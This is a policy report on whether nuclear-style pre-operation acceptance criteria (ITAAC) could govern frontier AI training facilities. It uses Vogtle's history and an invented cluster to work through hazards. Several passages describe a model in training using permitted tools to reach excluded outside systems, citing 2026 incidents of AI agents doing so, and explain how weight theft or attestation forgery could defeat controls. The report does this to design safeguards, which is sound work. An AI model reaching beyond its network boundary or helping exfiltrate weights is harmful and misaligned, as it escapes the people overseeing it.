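# Acceptance criteria and verification before AI training facilities may operate

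## What pre-operation acceptance is, and what a training facility consists of

Pre-operation acceptance is a safety control that bars the operator of a hazardous installation from starting it until inspections and tests show that it meets conditions written down in advance. Lifts and boilers go through simple versions of it. The most elaborate version is in American nuclear power, where a new reactor may not load fuel until it has met a list of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC). Since 2023, some writers on AI policy have argued that training the most capable AI models should require government approval beforehand. If governments adopt this requirement, someone will have to decide which properties of the building, machines and software an inspector should check, and what counts as a pass.

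An acceptance criterion is a condition, fixed in advance, that a facility or a training run must be shown to meet before it may operate. It has four parts: a design commitment, a test, a pass value and evidence. For a passenger lift in a new block of flats, the design commitment is the builder's promise that the brake will stop an overloaded car. To test this, an inspector loads the car with weights to, say, 125% of its rated load, sends it down at full speed and cuts the power. The pass value, written down before the test, is that the car stops within one metre. The evidence is a signed sheet recording the load, the stopping distance, the date and the brake's serial number.

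Without a stated pass value, the inspector has to decide on the spot, while tenants wait, whether a metre and a half is close enough. The serial number is needed so that someone can tell next year whether the brake in the shaft is the one that passed. These checks amount to acceptance only if the lift stays closed until it passes. Engineers call this a hold point, a stage that work may not pass until a named party releases it.

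### What acceptance is not

A licence to build comes before pre-operation acceptance and covers a design, because there is nothing yet to test. One document can grant permission both to build and to operate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, issues a combined licence of this kind. The NRC's *Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria (ITAAC)* explains that the company may run the finished plant only if it meets the ITAAC listed in the licence, and the NRC's *Pre-Operational ITAAC Hearing Process for New Reactors* describes the permission to operate as conditional. For AI, the clearest example of control at the construction stage is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill introduced in March 2026 that would stop new AI data centres from being built and so needs no acceptance criteria.

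Periodic audits take place after acceptance, when the installation is already running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to verify how companies use AI chips, rates periodic or surprise inspection of data centres as deployable now, though labour-intensive and unable to give continuous coverage. That rating applies only to the visit itself. The survey also cites a scale of audit assurance whose top level includes destructive testing of hardware samples and monitoring designed to catch active deception, which the scale's designers considered not yet feasible. An auditor and an acceptance inspector may well make the same checks, such as counting accelerators or inspecting locks, but if the result is unclear, a site under audit keeps running while people argue, whereas a site awaiting acceptance stays off.

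Evaluating finished models is the control AI companies know best. Testers probe a model for dangerous abilities, and the results bear on whether the developer may release it. A draft federal bill from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, also deals with finished models. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and a federal judge would have to agree. Acceptance before a training run would have to rest on other evidence, because there is no model yet to examine.

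### The facility, the cluster and the run

"Training facility" can mean a building, the machines inside it or the work the machines do. Distinguishing them helps because they consist of different things and often have different owners.

The outermost layer is the facility itself, which consists of the site, the building, the power supply, the cooling and the physical security. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the largest planned sites will need up to 5 gigawatts for a single training cluster, the output of several nuclear power plants. The owner may be a cloud company, a specialist landlord or the AI developer itself. The building and its electrical connection should last for decades, like those of other industrial plants.

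The cluster inside the building consists of AI accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of training, such as GPUs), a network fast enough for them to work on one job, storage, firmware, and the software that hands out work. A generation of accelerators has a useful life of a few years before newer chips make it uneconomic for the largest jobs. It is hard to say where a cluster ends. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers any set of chips with more computing capacity or accelerator memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The chips count as one set if they share a location, if the links between their host machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together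 on a job. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would qualify if they were in one building, even with no cable between them. The definition is broad so that nobody can hide a cluster by splitting it into pieces. An acceptance inspector might want a narrower definition that covers only the equipment that will run the job, but somebody would then have to check that no other equipment can join in.

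The innermost layer is the training run, one continuous effort to train a model from scratch or from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a partly trained model. A run consists of code, data, settings and the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The developer controls all of these. Belfield (2024) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the largest runs last months and use a large fraction of a company's computing power.

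A training run's size is usually measured in total arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), and a cluster's speed in operations per second. Multiplying the cluster's speed by the time gives the size of run it can complete. Sixteen H100s have a combined peak of 15,824 trillion operations per second, so at full speed they would need a little over seven days for a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and about two years for one of 10<sup>24</sup>. Real clusters fall well short of their peak, and at half speed both times double. A rule about runs therefore tends to come with a rule about clusters, because if the unsupervised clusters are small enough, nobody can finish a large run on them in a reasonable time.

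Most large language models go through two broad kinds of training. In pretraining, software adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, which normally follows, the model attempts tasks such as mathematical proofs or programming problems, often using software tools. An automatic checker or another model scores each result, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An inspector who arrives before training starts can, at least in principle, examine the pretraining data, which are already on disk. For reinforcement learning, the inspector can examine the tasks, tools and scoring rules, but not the attempts the model will learn from, because it has not made them yet. Scher and colleagues treat both kinds as training runs, but set a lower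 ceiling for any training done after pretraining (10<sup>23</sup> FLOP rather than 10<sup>24</sup>).

Sometimes one company holds all three layers, but often a developer rents the cluster from a cloud provider, which may in turn lease the building. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that the provider could probably use its billing records and basic technical data on how its hardware runs to tell a large training run from everyday use of a finished model (inference) and to estimate the amount of computation. The provider cannot confirm what kind of data went into the training, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

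A rented cluster therefore needs sign-off from more than one party. The landlord can vouch for the cooling and physical security, the provider for the chips and network, and only the developer for the training code. When one company owns everything, the paperwork is simpler, but no second party has its own records to compare. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply in that case, so that a developer cannot escape them by calling its usage internal.

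### Where the idea of approving a training run came from

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed that governments might require a licence to deploy the most capable AI models widely, and potentially another to develop them. The reasons it gave for regulating models before release were mostly practical. Thieves can steal a model before launch, or insiders can leak it. Developers also use new models internally and give them to paid testers well before public release, and they may never release some models to the public. A development licence could require, for instance, protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run.

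They conceded that approval at the development stage is less common than approval for sale, but they found precedents in the United States: experimental aircraft need a special certificate before they may fly, and most people who hold certain highly dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the federal government, pass security checks and submit to inspections. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities and possibly excessive for the models of the time. They worried that premature rules would lock in a poor understanding of the technology or entrench established companies. They also described the standards that a licence would enforce as nascent, a difficulty that acceptance criteria would have to overcome.

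Belfield, in a paper dated September 2024 and posted in July 2025, proposed putting the idea into practice in three stages. Companies would first notify the government of a planned frontier run. Later they would also have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually, regulators might have to approve each run beforehand, as they already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. He expected the extra burden to be small because companies already plan such runs at length and, by his count, only a few companies could carry them out, each once or twice a year. That count depends heavily on how a run is defined. Scher and colleagues' draft counts every round of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning as a separate run, so a regulator who adopted that definition without a high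 size threshold would have to handle far more than one or two runs a year per company.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examined whether American courts would uphold a scheme that required approval to train a model, release its weights or provide access to it over the internet. They thought the scheme could survive if Congress passed a law for it, but doubted that administrative procedure could keep pace with AI. One of their examples was the NRC, which issues construction permits and operating licences. They borrowed its requirement for built-in accident prevention, which for AI might mean isolation from outside networks and barriers against model theft, but did not explain how an inspector would confirm that those features worked.

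The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes closest to requiring acceptance before a run. Any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need an advance report containing all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors present at the training facility would have to approve the run in writing before it began. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body would agree beforehand to small changes that the developer could make mid-run. All four parts of a criterion are recognisable here: a promise (approved techniques only), a method (inspectors read the code), a pass value (no unlisted techniques) and a record (the written approval).

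It is still an odd model for a licensing regime, because its purpose is to halt progress at the frontier. Training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be illegal, with narrow exceptions, and the authors estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, took four or five times that. They acknowledge that there is no political will for such a treaty. Their reason for limiting computation and techniques matters more to anyone writing criteria. They would rather have limited what a model can do, but they think nobody can confidently predict that before training it.

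The idea reached Congress in September 2026, when Senator Sanders announced a bill that combines a ban on superintelligence with a pause on advanced AI development, as reported in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). According to Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the pause would last until a new federal agency had rules and model review processes in place. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes the effect as a permit system that gives the agency full access to developers' data centres. The bill's prospects are unclear at best. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects the new Democratic majorities to press for AI legislation but calls the scope and timing of any law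 uncertain under divided government.

Nobody appears to have proposed ITAAC for AI by name. The existing proposals include the hold point, and some borrow from nuclear licensing in general terms, but there is no published equivalent for training facilities of the list of commitments, tests and pass values that a reactor builder works through. Applying the method to AI is therefore an inference from these proposals, and it could fail in two ways. First, it may not be possible to write criteria that a facility can clearly pass or fail, because what people most want to know is what the model will be able to do, and that cannot be measured at the time of the test. Second, a pass may no longer be valid once technicians have replaced the first failed accelerators and the developer has changed the training code.

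## How a nuclear plant gets permission to load fuel

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company obtained a construction permit, built its nuclear plant and then applied for a licence to operate it. While Congress was still considering the bill, industry representatives complained that they would have to finish a plant with no assurance of a licence to run it, even if it met every specification in the permit. They asked for a single licence that would set out the conditions for operation from the start. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created such a licence in April 1989 and recounted this history in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

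In the 35 years between, the builder carried the risk that the regulator would require changes to a finished plant. In 1961 the Supreme Court confirmed that the regulator could wait until construction was complete to make its final safety findings. Hearings on the operating licence could therefore consider the design of a plant that was already built. If the regulator then wanted, say, more distance between two emergency cooling lines, the company would have to tear out finished pipework while its plant stood idle.

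### Settling the design before construction

The 1989 rule, known as Part 52, lets companies settle most questions before they build anything. A reactor vendor can ask the NRC to certify a standard design, and a power company can ask it to approve a site. A company applying for a combined licence can then rely on both approvals. The rule left the two-licence route open as an alternative.

Part 52 splits one judgement into two. Under the old system, once a plant was complete, the NRC had to find that the company had built it, and would run it, in conformity with the application and the law. Under Part 52, the NRC decides before construction that meeting a particular list of criteria would give reasonable assurance of this conformity, and opponents can contest the list at that point. After construction, the NRC decides only whether the plant meets the criteria. This removed the risk that the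 NRC would reopen the design after the company had spent its money, but a company still may not run a plant that was built badly and fails the criteria.

The NRC received over 70 sets of comments on its draft, and the deepest disagreements concerned the hearing after construction. The Department of Energy opposed holding one, arguing that federal administrative law exempts decisions resting solely on inspections and tests from formal hearings, and that a list of tests with agreed pass values fits the exemption. The NRC accepted this for findings that rest on test results alone, but it doubted that every criterion would leave no room for judgement. It also warned that trying to remove all judgement from the criteria could badly delay the licence itself. The NRC expected this even for a technology with decades of operating experience, so the problem is likely to be worse for a younger one.

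Opponents of nuclear power wanted a much wider hearing. The Union of Concerned Scientists called a licensing proceeding without uncertainty a sham, and an Ohio citizens' group said that each side would have a 50% chance in a perfectly fair one. The NRC replied that if opponents could contest every design question twice at even odds, they would have a 75% chance of winning at least once (1 − ½ × ½). This calculation assumes that the two hearings are independent, which is doubtful because both panels would see much the same evidence. The NRC's better argument was that the rule already let the public contest the design before construction, and that a second full hearing would bring back the risk the combined licence was meant to remove.

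The opponents did lose the chance, offered in the draft rule, to argue at the final hearing that significant new information called for a change to the site or design. The final rule sends complaints about the licence terms to a separate petition process. A petition does not stop fuel loading unless the NRC grants it and makes its order effective immediately.

### The legal test and the wording of an item

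Section 52.97(b) of the federal regulations, published in eCFR's *Issuance of combined licenses* (2007), sets the legal test. The NRC must write into the licence the inspections, tests and analyses that the company has to perform. It must also include the acceptance criteria that are "necessary and sufficient" for reasonable assurance that the company has built the plant, and will operate it, in conformity with the licence, the Atomic Energy Act and the NRC's rules. Congress put the same test in the act, as OpenJurist's *Construction permits and operating licenses* shows.

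"Sufficient" is more demanding than "necessary" because it requires the NRC to think of every important check before it issues the licence. "Necessary" keeps out trivial checks, and the NRC's draft guidance tells applicants to make no entry for equipment with no discernible safety significance. "Reasonable assurance" is less than certainty. The test also concerns conformity with the licence, so it relies on the safety analysis behind the licence. If the analysts overlooked a type of accident, a plant could pass every item and still be vulnerable to it.

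The same guidance describes a three-column table for the items. The first column gives the design commitment, worded as closely as possible to the design description. The second gives the inspection, test or analysis, and the third gives the acceptance criterion, which should be objective and unambiguous. If the criterion is a number, the NRC prefers the value used in the safety analysis to the designers' target. Suppose designers specify a pump for 1,200 litres a minute, but the accident analysis requires only 1,000. The pass value should then be 1,000, because a pump that delivers 1,100 misses its design target without undermining the safety analysis.

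The NRC also prefers testing equipment in its final position to testing it at the factory. It asks applicants for a cross-reference table that links the important assumptions in the safety analysis to the items used to check them. An engineer considering a later design change can use the table to see which items it would affect.

Most items in a licence come from the certified design, and the rest concern the particular site. For the new Units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the items are in Appendix C of each licence. The examples below are paraphrased from items for a small modular reactor designed by the American company NuScale. Cranston (2019) sent them to NuScale on behalf of the NRC, as part of a draft under review, in *Request for Additional Information No. 522 eRAI No. 9681 (14)*.

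| Design commitment | Inspection, test or analysis | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The listed piping in the reactor module complies with the engineering code for nuclear components. | Inspect the design reports that the code requires for the piping as built. | The reports exist and conclude that the piping as built meets the code. |
| Safety equipment is protected from the effects of a failure in high- or moderate-energy piping. | Inspect and analyse the pipes and protective features as built. | The protective features match the hazard report for the plant as built, and the safety equipment is shielded from the effects or qualified to withstand them. |

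Neither criterion contains a number. The piping item is met when suitable documents show that the piping complies, and under the draft's definitions the report can be a simple form that refers to supporting papers. This keeps the list short, since one line can cover a whole system's calculations, but it also means that whoever checks the item is largely reading a record of other people's checks. Other items are numerical, such as one that requires the steel in the part of the reactor vessel around the core to have a toughness of 75 foot-pounds in a standard impact test.

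Under the draft's general provisions, if a criterion does not specify the temperature, pressure or other conditions of a test, the company may choose them. If a criterion requires only that a valve close, the company could therefore test it in a cold, unpressurised pipe, even if the valve has to close against a jet of steam in operation. For plants with several identical reactor modules, the draft requires the company to complete an item only once, for the lead module, if it concerns shared equipment or an analysis that is the same for every module. The company must complete items about a module's own equipment separately for each module.

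### The timetable before fuel loading

The company carries out the inspections, tests and analyses itself. NRC inspectors check the related work on site during construction. When the company finishes an item, it sends the NRC a closure notice explaining how the plant meets the criterion. NRC staff review the notice and publish their conclusions. If new information later undermines the basis for a closed item, the company has to report it and document how it resolved the problem, according to the NRC's overview of the process.

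The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in 1989 that signing off on work during construction would settle the matter before the public could challenge it. The NRC replied that only its staff sign off on individual items, and that the Commission (the appointed members who head the agency) makes no finding until construction is complete.

The dates below count back from the day the company plans to load fuel. They come from the rule in eCFR's *Operation under a combined license* and the NRC's published closure and hearing schedules.

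| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| During construction | The company sends a closure notice for each finished item, and NRC staff review it. |
| At least 270 days before fuel loading | The company tells the NRC the planned date, then updates it every 30 days. |
| Between 285 and 210 days before | The NRC publishes a notice of intended operation. |
| By 225 days before | The company lists the items it has not finished and explains how it will complete them. |
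| Within 60 days of the NRC's notice | Members of the public may request a hearing. |
| Within the next 25 days | The company and NRC staff answer the requests. |
| Within a further 30 days | The Commission decides whether to hold a hearing. |
| Over roughly the next 70 to 94 days | The parties exchange documents and testimony, and the presiding officer holds the hearing and decides. |
| Before fuel loading | The company reports that all items are complete, and the NRC finds that the plant meets all the criteria. |

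If the NRC publishes its notice 210 days before the planned fuel loading and every stage in the schedule takes the longest time shown, the decision comes one day before loading. The regulation allows the NRC to publish as late as 180 days ahead, but the agency aims for 210.

The notice of unfinished items exists because some tests cannot be done until the plant is nearly complete, months after opponents must file their objections. For each unfinished item, the company must state which procedures and analytical methods it will use. An opponent can then argue, before the test is done, that the plant will not meet the criterion.

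A person who requests a hearing must have standing (a sufficient stake in the outcome) and present a prima facie case (evidence strong enough to succeed if nobody rebuts it). The evidence must show that the plant has not met or will not meet at least one criterion, and that the failure would have specific operational consequences serious enough to deny the public reasonable assurance of adequate protection. Proving that a contractor left out a required test record would not be enough without explaining what could go wrong in the running plant. The request cannot raise environmental objections. The NRC describes this opportunity for a hearing as very narrow.

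Even a successful hearing request does not necessarily delay the plant. If the hearing runs past the planned date, the Commission can allow interim operation, provided that NRC staff have found all the criteria met and the Commission finds reasonable assurance of adequate protection in the meantime. The Commission must consider the opponents' evidence when deciding this.

The last step is for the NRC to find, under section 52.103(g), that the plant meets the acceptance criteria. It made this finding for Vogtle Unit 3 on 3 August 2022. After the finding, the ITAAC are no longer legal requirements, except for any item still in a hearing, which remains one until the case ends. The purpose of the ITAAC is to establish whether the company built the plant it promised. Once the plant is running, it has to obey the operating limits in its licence, and separate rules govern later changes to the plant.

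### The cable defects at Vogtle Unit 3

A reactor has duplicate sets of safety equipment so that the plant stays protected if one set fails. Duplication helps little if the cables for several sets run close together, or beside ordinary cables that could short-circuit and damage them. Builders therefore route cables through trays and conduits that keep them apart, so that a single event cannot disable the duplicate equipment (NRC, 2021). At Unit 3, workers had broken the separation rules in many places.

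Early signs of poor workmanship appeared elsewhere in the electrical system. In July 2020 Southern Nuclear, the company that runs the site, recorded that workers had incorrectly fitted fasteners on six battery racks. Its investigation concluded that staff had noticed several such faults and corrected them as "work-in-progress" without reporting them. As a result, nobody had seen the pattern. The company logged 57 reports about cable separation in November and December 2020, and issued a stop-work order in March 2021. These details come from *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 3 and 4* (2021), the NRC's report on a special inspection that June and July.

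In April 2021, NRC inspectors found more violations inside 16 switchgear cabinets used to shut down the reactor and its coolant pumps. The installation specification required one inch of vertical and horizontal clearance between safety cables and ordinary cables in these cabinets. According to NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* (2021), the final decision in the case, the company had not at first recorded that its own search needed to extend inside such panels.

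The NRC counted about 600 separation discrepancies across 22 systems. The company's quality-control inspectors had examined the work covered by at least 26 completed work packages and missed defects. The company investigated and blamed a culture in which people did not follow or enforce standards. In November 2021 the NRC confirmed two violations and rated both as having low to moderate safety significance.

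The one-inch rule determined whether the clearance was adequate, but deciding how much a breach mattered took engineering judgement. Southern Nuclear submitted a risk analysis to show that the violation in the cabinets had very low significance. The NRC's standard method indicated a substantial risk, but agency staff thought this was an upper limit because the method treated the affected systems as already failed, when they were only exposed to a possible cable fault. The staff settled on a rating in between, partly because the data on cable failures were uncertain.

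The requirement to meet the acceptance criteria before loading fuel worked as intended. The NRC saw no immediate safety concern because the reactor had no fuel in it, and the company had to resolve any separation problem that affected the ITAAC before the final finding. NRC inspectors planned to check the plant room by room. When the NRC later inspected the company's response to the two violations, it reported no new findings.

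The list of criteria did less to expose the defects. The company found the wider cable problem through its own walkdowns (inspections of the installed equipment on foot), and the NRC's special inspection dealt with quality control and left the ITAAC checks to other inspectors. The missed defects also show a weakness in accepting items based on a report. If quality-control inspectors overlook a defect, the report may wrongly state that the work complies, and a regulator who reads only the report will agree. To guard against this, the NRC has its own inspectors look at the cables.

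### What made the method workable

The people who wrote a reactor's acceptance criteria knew in detail what the company was going to build. For improved versions of existing water-cooled reactors, the 1989 rule allowed certification only if the design covered every part of the plant that could affect safe operation, apart from features specific to the site. The NRC required this scope because experience had shown that equipment outside the reactor's own buildings could affect safety inside them. The design also had to be detailed enough for the designers to complete the specifications for purchasing and construction.

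They also knew how such a plant could fail. Engineers can start from a burst pipe, calculate how much cooling the core needs, and work back to the flow that a particular pump must deliver to pass its test. Where the NRC lacked this experience, it wanted physical evidence first. It expected to require prototype testing for most advanced designs that did not use ordinary water as a coolant, since their safety features had never operated in a licensed American plant. It thought it very unlikely that it would certify any advanced design on analysis alone.

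Many items on the resulting list are properties that an inspector can measure or see, such as a flow rate, a clearance or the position of a wall. Emergency planning is an exception. The law requires criteria for it too, and the evidence includes whether people have put a programme in place.

It also helped that the company can close items over years of construction. At Unit 3, it had 21 months between the first run of cable-separation reports and the final finding. The formal timetable of 270 days is also short for a plant licensed for up to 40 years. It takes up less than 2% of that period, but it would take up nearly a fifth of the life of an AI accelerator that stays useful for four years.

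### What Part 53 keeps

In March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, a new set of licensing rules meant for reactors of any type. The rules are optional, according to the opening section reproduced in Lexaris' *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*. For companies that choose a combined licence under Part 53, the rules keep the ITAAC system almost word for word. eCFR's *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals* contains the same "necessary and sufficient" test, the same notices at 270 and 225 days, the same 60 days for hearing requests and the same burden on the person requesting a hearing. The NRC must still find that the plant meets the criteria before the plant may operate, and the criteria still lapse afterwards.

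Under Part 53, a company may keep building and testing before the NRC has accepted any item, but it does so at its own risk. Individual items are therefore not hold points, and the legal bar applies only at the end, when the company wants to load fuel.

When a factory builds and fuels a reactor before delivery, fuel loading does not mark the start of the danger on site. For these reactors, the NRC instead counts the 225-day deadline back from the date on which the company plans to start removing the features that prevent a chain reaction, since that step makes the reactor capable of running.

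Part 53 also keeps the two-licence route. To issue an operating licence, the NRC must find that the company has substantially completed the plant in conformity with its permit, and must have reasonable assurance that the plant can run without endangering the public. The company can start building without a complete list of tests and pass values. This gives more flexibility to a builder whose design is still changing, but it brings back much of the uncertainty that the industry complained about in 1954.

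## Choosing what to accept and what the criteria must guarantee

Nuclear engineers set their pass values by starting from a way a reactor could hurt people and working back to a part they could test. Writers of criteria for AI training need to do the same. They name a harm, describe the events that would lead to it, and look for a point where a checkable safeguard would interrupt those events. The claim that the safeguard will work becomes an acceptance criterion once it has a test and a pass value.

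Alder Creek is an invented facility with 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers. A cloud provider owns the building and the cluster, and an AI developer rents all of it for a 90-day pretraining run, followed by reinforcement learning with software tools. If each accelerator is as fast as an H100 and runs at 40% of its peak speed, pretraining takes about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That is three times the threshold above which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a model to the government.

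### From a hazard to a criterion

Theft of the model's weights is the easiest hazard to work through. Running a trained model costs far less than training one, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, so a thief who copies the weights gets a model he could never have afforded to train. The claim should therefore be that nobody can take a usable copy out of Alder Creek during the run.

A thief could send a model's weights out over the internet connection. If the model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, the file is 16 trillion bits, and an ordinary business line of one gigabit per second could send it in about four and a half hours. If all outgoing traffic is kept below 2 megabits per second, sending the file takes the full 90 days. Engineers can often compress weights to a quarter of their size and still have a useful model, so a safer limit is 0.5 megabits per second. An inspector can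 test the limit by trying to send data faster. Preventing an employee from walking out with a disk drive requires a separate criterion about doors and searches.

The other three hazards lead to different claims, and different layers control them.

| Hazard | Layer that mainly controls it | Claim to establish before the start |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Facility and cluster | Nobody can take a usable copy of the weights out during the run. |
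| Undeclared or oversized runs | Cluster | Declared work accounts for the accelerators' time, within a stated margin. |
| A model in training acts on outside systems | Cluster (network boundary) and run (choice of tools) | The model's commands can reach only the systems on an agreed list. |
| A trained model with dangerous abilities | Run | The run will not produce such a model. |

Undeclared runs are hard to rule out because one can fit into a very small share of a facility's computing time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of what every chip did, lets a verifier check it, and shows that too few unexplained hours remain for a forbidden run. In 90 days Alder Creek has 216 million accelerator-hours. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the ceiling in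 the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would use about 700,000 of them, or a third of 1%. If the operator records 1% of the hours as maintenance and nobody can confirm it, those hours would be enough for three such runs.

A model has little opportunity to act during pretraining. In reinforcement learning with tools, it runs programs and sends requests. A gap in the barriers around it can then let it reach other people's computers, as AI agents did in several incidents in 2026. The provider's engineers set the network boundary, while the developer decides which tools the model gets. An inspector can test the boundary by trying to contact forbidden systems from where the model's programs will run.

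Dangerous abilities are much harder to rule out. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of a model that enables a non-expert to design and make a biological weapon. The developer could remove texts about pathogens from the training data, and an inspector could confirm the removal, but nobody can calculate how much of the ability would remain. The building can help contain such a model, but it doesn't affect whether the training run produces one.

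### How a cluster differs from a reactor

A reactor's hazard follows largely from its design, whereas a cluster's hazard depends on what its users train. Engineers who know a reactor's fuel, power level and pressure can work out how much heat the plant must remove after a shutdown, regardless of who buys the electricity. Alder Creek could train a weather model in January and a model that breaks into computer networks in June on the same hardware. If the acceptance covered only the building, the same certificate would cover both runs.

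A good reply to this is that theft and undeclared computing do depend on the facility. An inspector can check the locks, network links and number of chips without knowing what the model will do. That justifies a facility acceptance, but how much a theft matters still depends on what is stolen, so a weather model needs less protection than the second model.

When loads vary, engineers rate equipment for the heaviest one they will allow, as they do with a lift. Alder Creek's acceptance could likewise cover runs up to a stated size, with a stated set of tools, and a developer who wanted more would have to apply again. Each new run could then add its own criteria without reopening the facility's. Under section 52.97 of the US nuclear regulations in eCFR, the NRC may similarly find, when it issues a combined licence, that a plant already meets some of the criteria from an earlier site or design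 approval. Those criteria are then removed from the list.

An AI developer can also describe less of its design in advance than a nuclear applicant can. The NRC's review plan states that applicants must write the top-level design descriptions before anyone can prepare the ITAAC. Alder Creek's provider can describe its power supply, racks and network in that way, and the developer can describe its code and pretraining data. But the developer cannot describe the model's abilities in that way, because it does not design them one by one.

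Developers also do not know in advance how a run might go wrong. Anderljung and colleagues report that a model's overall error tends to fall smoothly as developers use more computation and data, but that particular abilities have improved suddenly. Their examples include modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. They acknowledge that other researchers dispute whether these jumps are real. Even if the sceptics are right, an inspector who knew the model's exact overall error would not know whether it could help someone make a weapon.

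Most AI expertise is inside the companies. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, started with more expertise than the industry because the American military had developed the technology first, according to *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024).

The timetable fits badly too. The 270 days' notice required before fuel loading is three times as long as Alder Creek's pretraining run.

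### Four grades of checkability

Claims about physical facts are the easiest to check beforehand, such as the number of accelerators, the cables that leave a hall and the locks on its doors. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments gave them access. These facts are also hard to change unnoticed. For example, removing 1,000 accelerators from Alder Creek would require getting 125 servers past the cameras.

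Configuration covers settings such as firmware versions, network rules and the list of accounts that can read the weights. An administrator can change these with one command minutes after an inspector verifies them, so a claim about configuration is much stronger if the machines keep reporting their state. One way to do this is attestation, in which a device sends a cryptographically signed report of its identity and software. The signature is only as trustworthy as the protection of the secret key used to make it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a chip that reports its own location. Anyone who extracts its key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

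Procedures work only if people follow them. Alder Creek might require two employees to approve every copy of the weights, or an engineer to stop the run when an alarm sounds. An inspector can read these instructions and watch a drill, but cannot know whether a tired night shift will follow the instructions weeks into the run.

The nuclear regulator, the NRC, mostly kept procedures out of its acceptance tests, known as ITAAC. When NRC staff proposed ITAAC for operational programmes, one commissioner objected that the Commission had agreed in the late 1980s to apply ITAAC only to "hardware". The NRC (2002) mostly agreed with him, deciding that ITAAC should cover only matters that nobody can settle before construction. A programme other than emergency planning needs no ITAAC if the application describes it fully and the NRC finds it acceptable. This arrangement relies on ordinary inspection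 and enforcement over a plant's decades of operation, but a 90-day training run gives inspectors much less time to notice that staff have stopped following the rules.

The behaviour of a model that does not yet exist is the hardest thing to check. The inspector can look at earlier models, small trial runs and the planned data, but these give only indirect evidence of how the new model will behave. Testing is difficult even after training. Scher and Thiergart consider the science of evaluation so immature that governments may be unable to verify many important properties of finished models, even if they solve the security problems of giving each other access to them.

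Nuclear Engineering International describes a method for reactors in which a panel scores the ITAAC so that NRC inspectors spend their time where inspection gives the most assurance. This is a sensible way to use inspectors once a complete list of criteria exists, but it would be a bad way to choose the criteria, because at Alder Creek it would favour locks and chip counts, which inspectors can check well, over the model's abilities.

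### Necessary and sufficient

Under the nuclear test, a list of criteria must be both necessary and sufficient. A surprising number of possible criteria are unnecessary for AI. If Alder Creek's cooling fails, the servers shut down and the provider loses money, but none of the four hazards gets worse, so cooling can be left to the commercial tests. The number of accelerators has to stay on the list, even though it looks like a clerical detail, because no one can account for chip time without first counting the chips.

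Whether a list is sufficient depends on the hazard. For theft, the writer must first specify the attacker, because measures that stop a criminal gang may fail against a foreign intelligence service that is paying one of the facility's employees. Security specialists can then list the ways out of the building and set a criterion for each, though they may still overlook one.

A list that rules out an undeclared run at Alder Creek may not prevent one elsewhere, or one that uses Alder Creek as one of several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips in separate places could carry out a large run together, so the criteria must cover the cluster's outside links as well as its size.

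The provider could disconnect the cluster during pretraining to keep the model away from outside systems. In reinforcement learning with tools, every system the model is permitted to use could give it a way to reach others. If the list of permitted systems includes a service that runs programs for its users, the model might use it to contact a computer that the list excludes. Inspectors would have to check what each permitted system can do, and the assurance weakens as the list grows. More tools also mean more outgoing traffic, so the 0.5-megabit limit against theft might have to rise just when the model has become more valuable.

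Meeting the acceptance criteria is not sufficient to ensure that a model lacks dangerous abilities. A nuclear plant that conforms to its licence is reasonably safe because a safety analysis connects the pumps and pipes in the licence with what would happen in an accident. No comparable analysis can predict what a model will be able to do from the training run's code, data and FLOP. A developer could follow the declared plan exactly and still produce a model that helps people make weapons. Adding more checks would not solve this, since each would confirm only that the developer had followed the plan.

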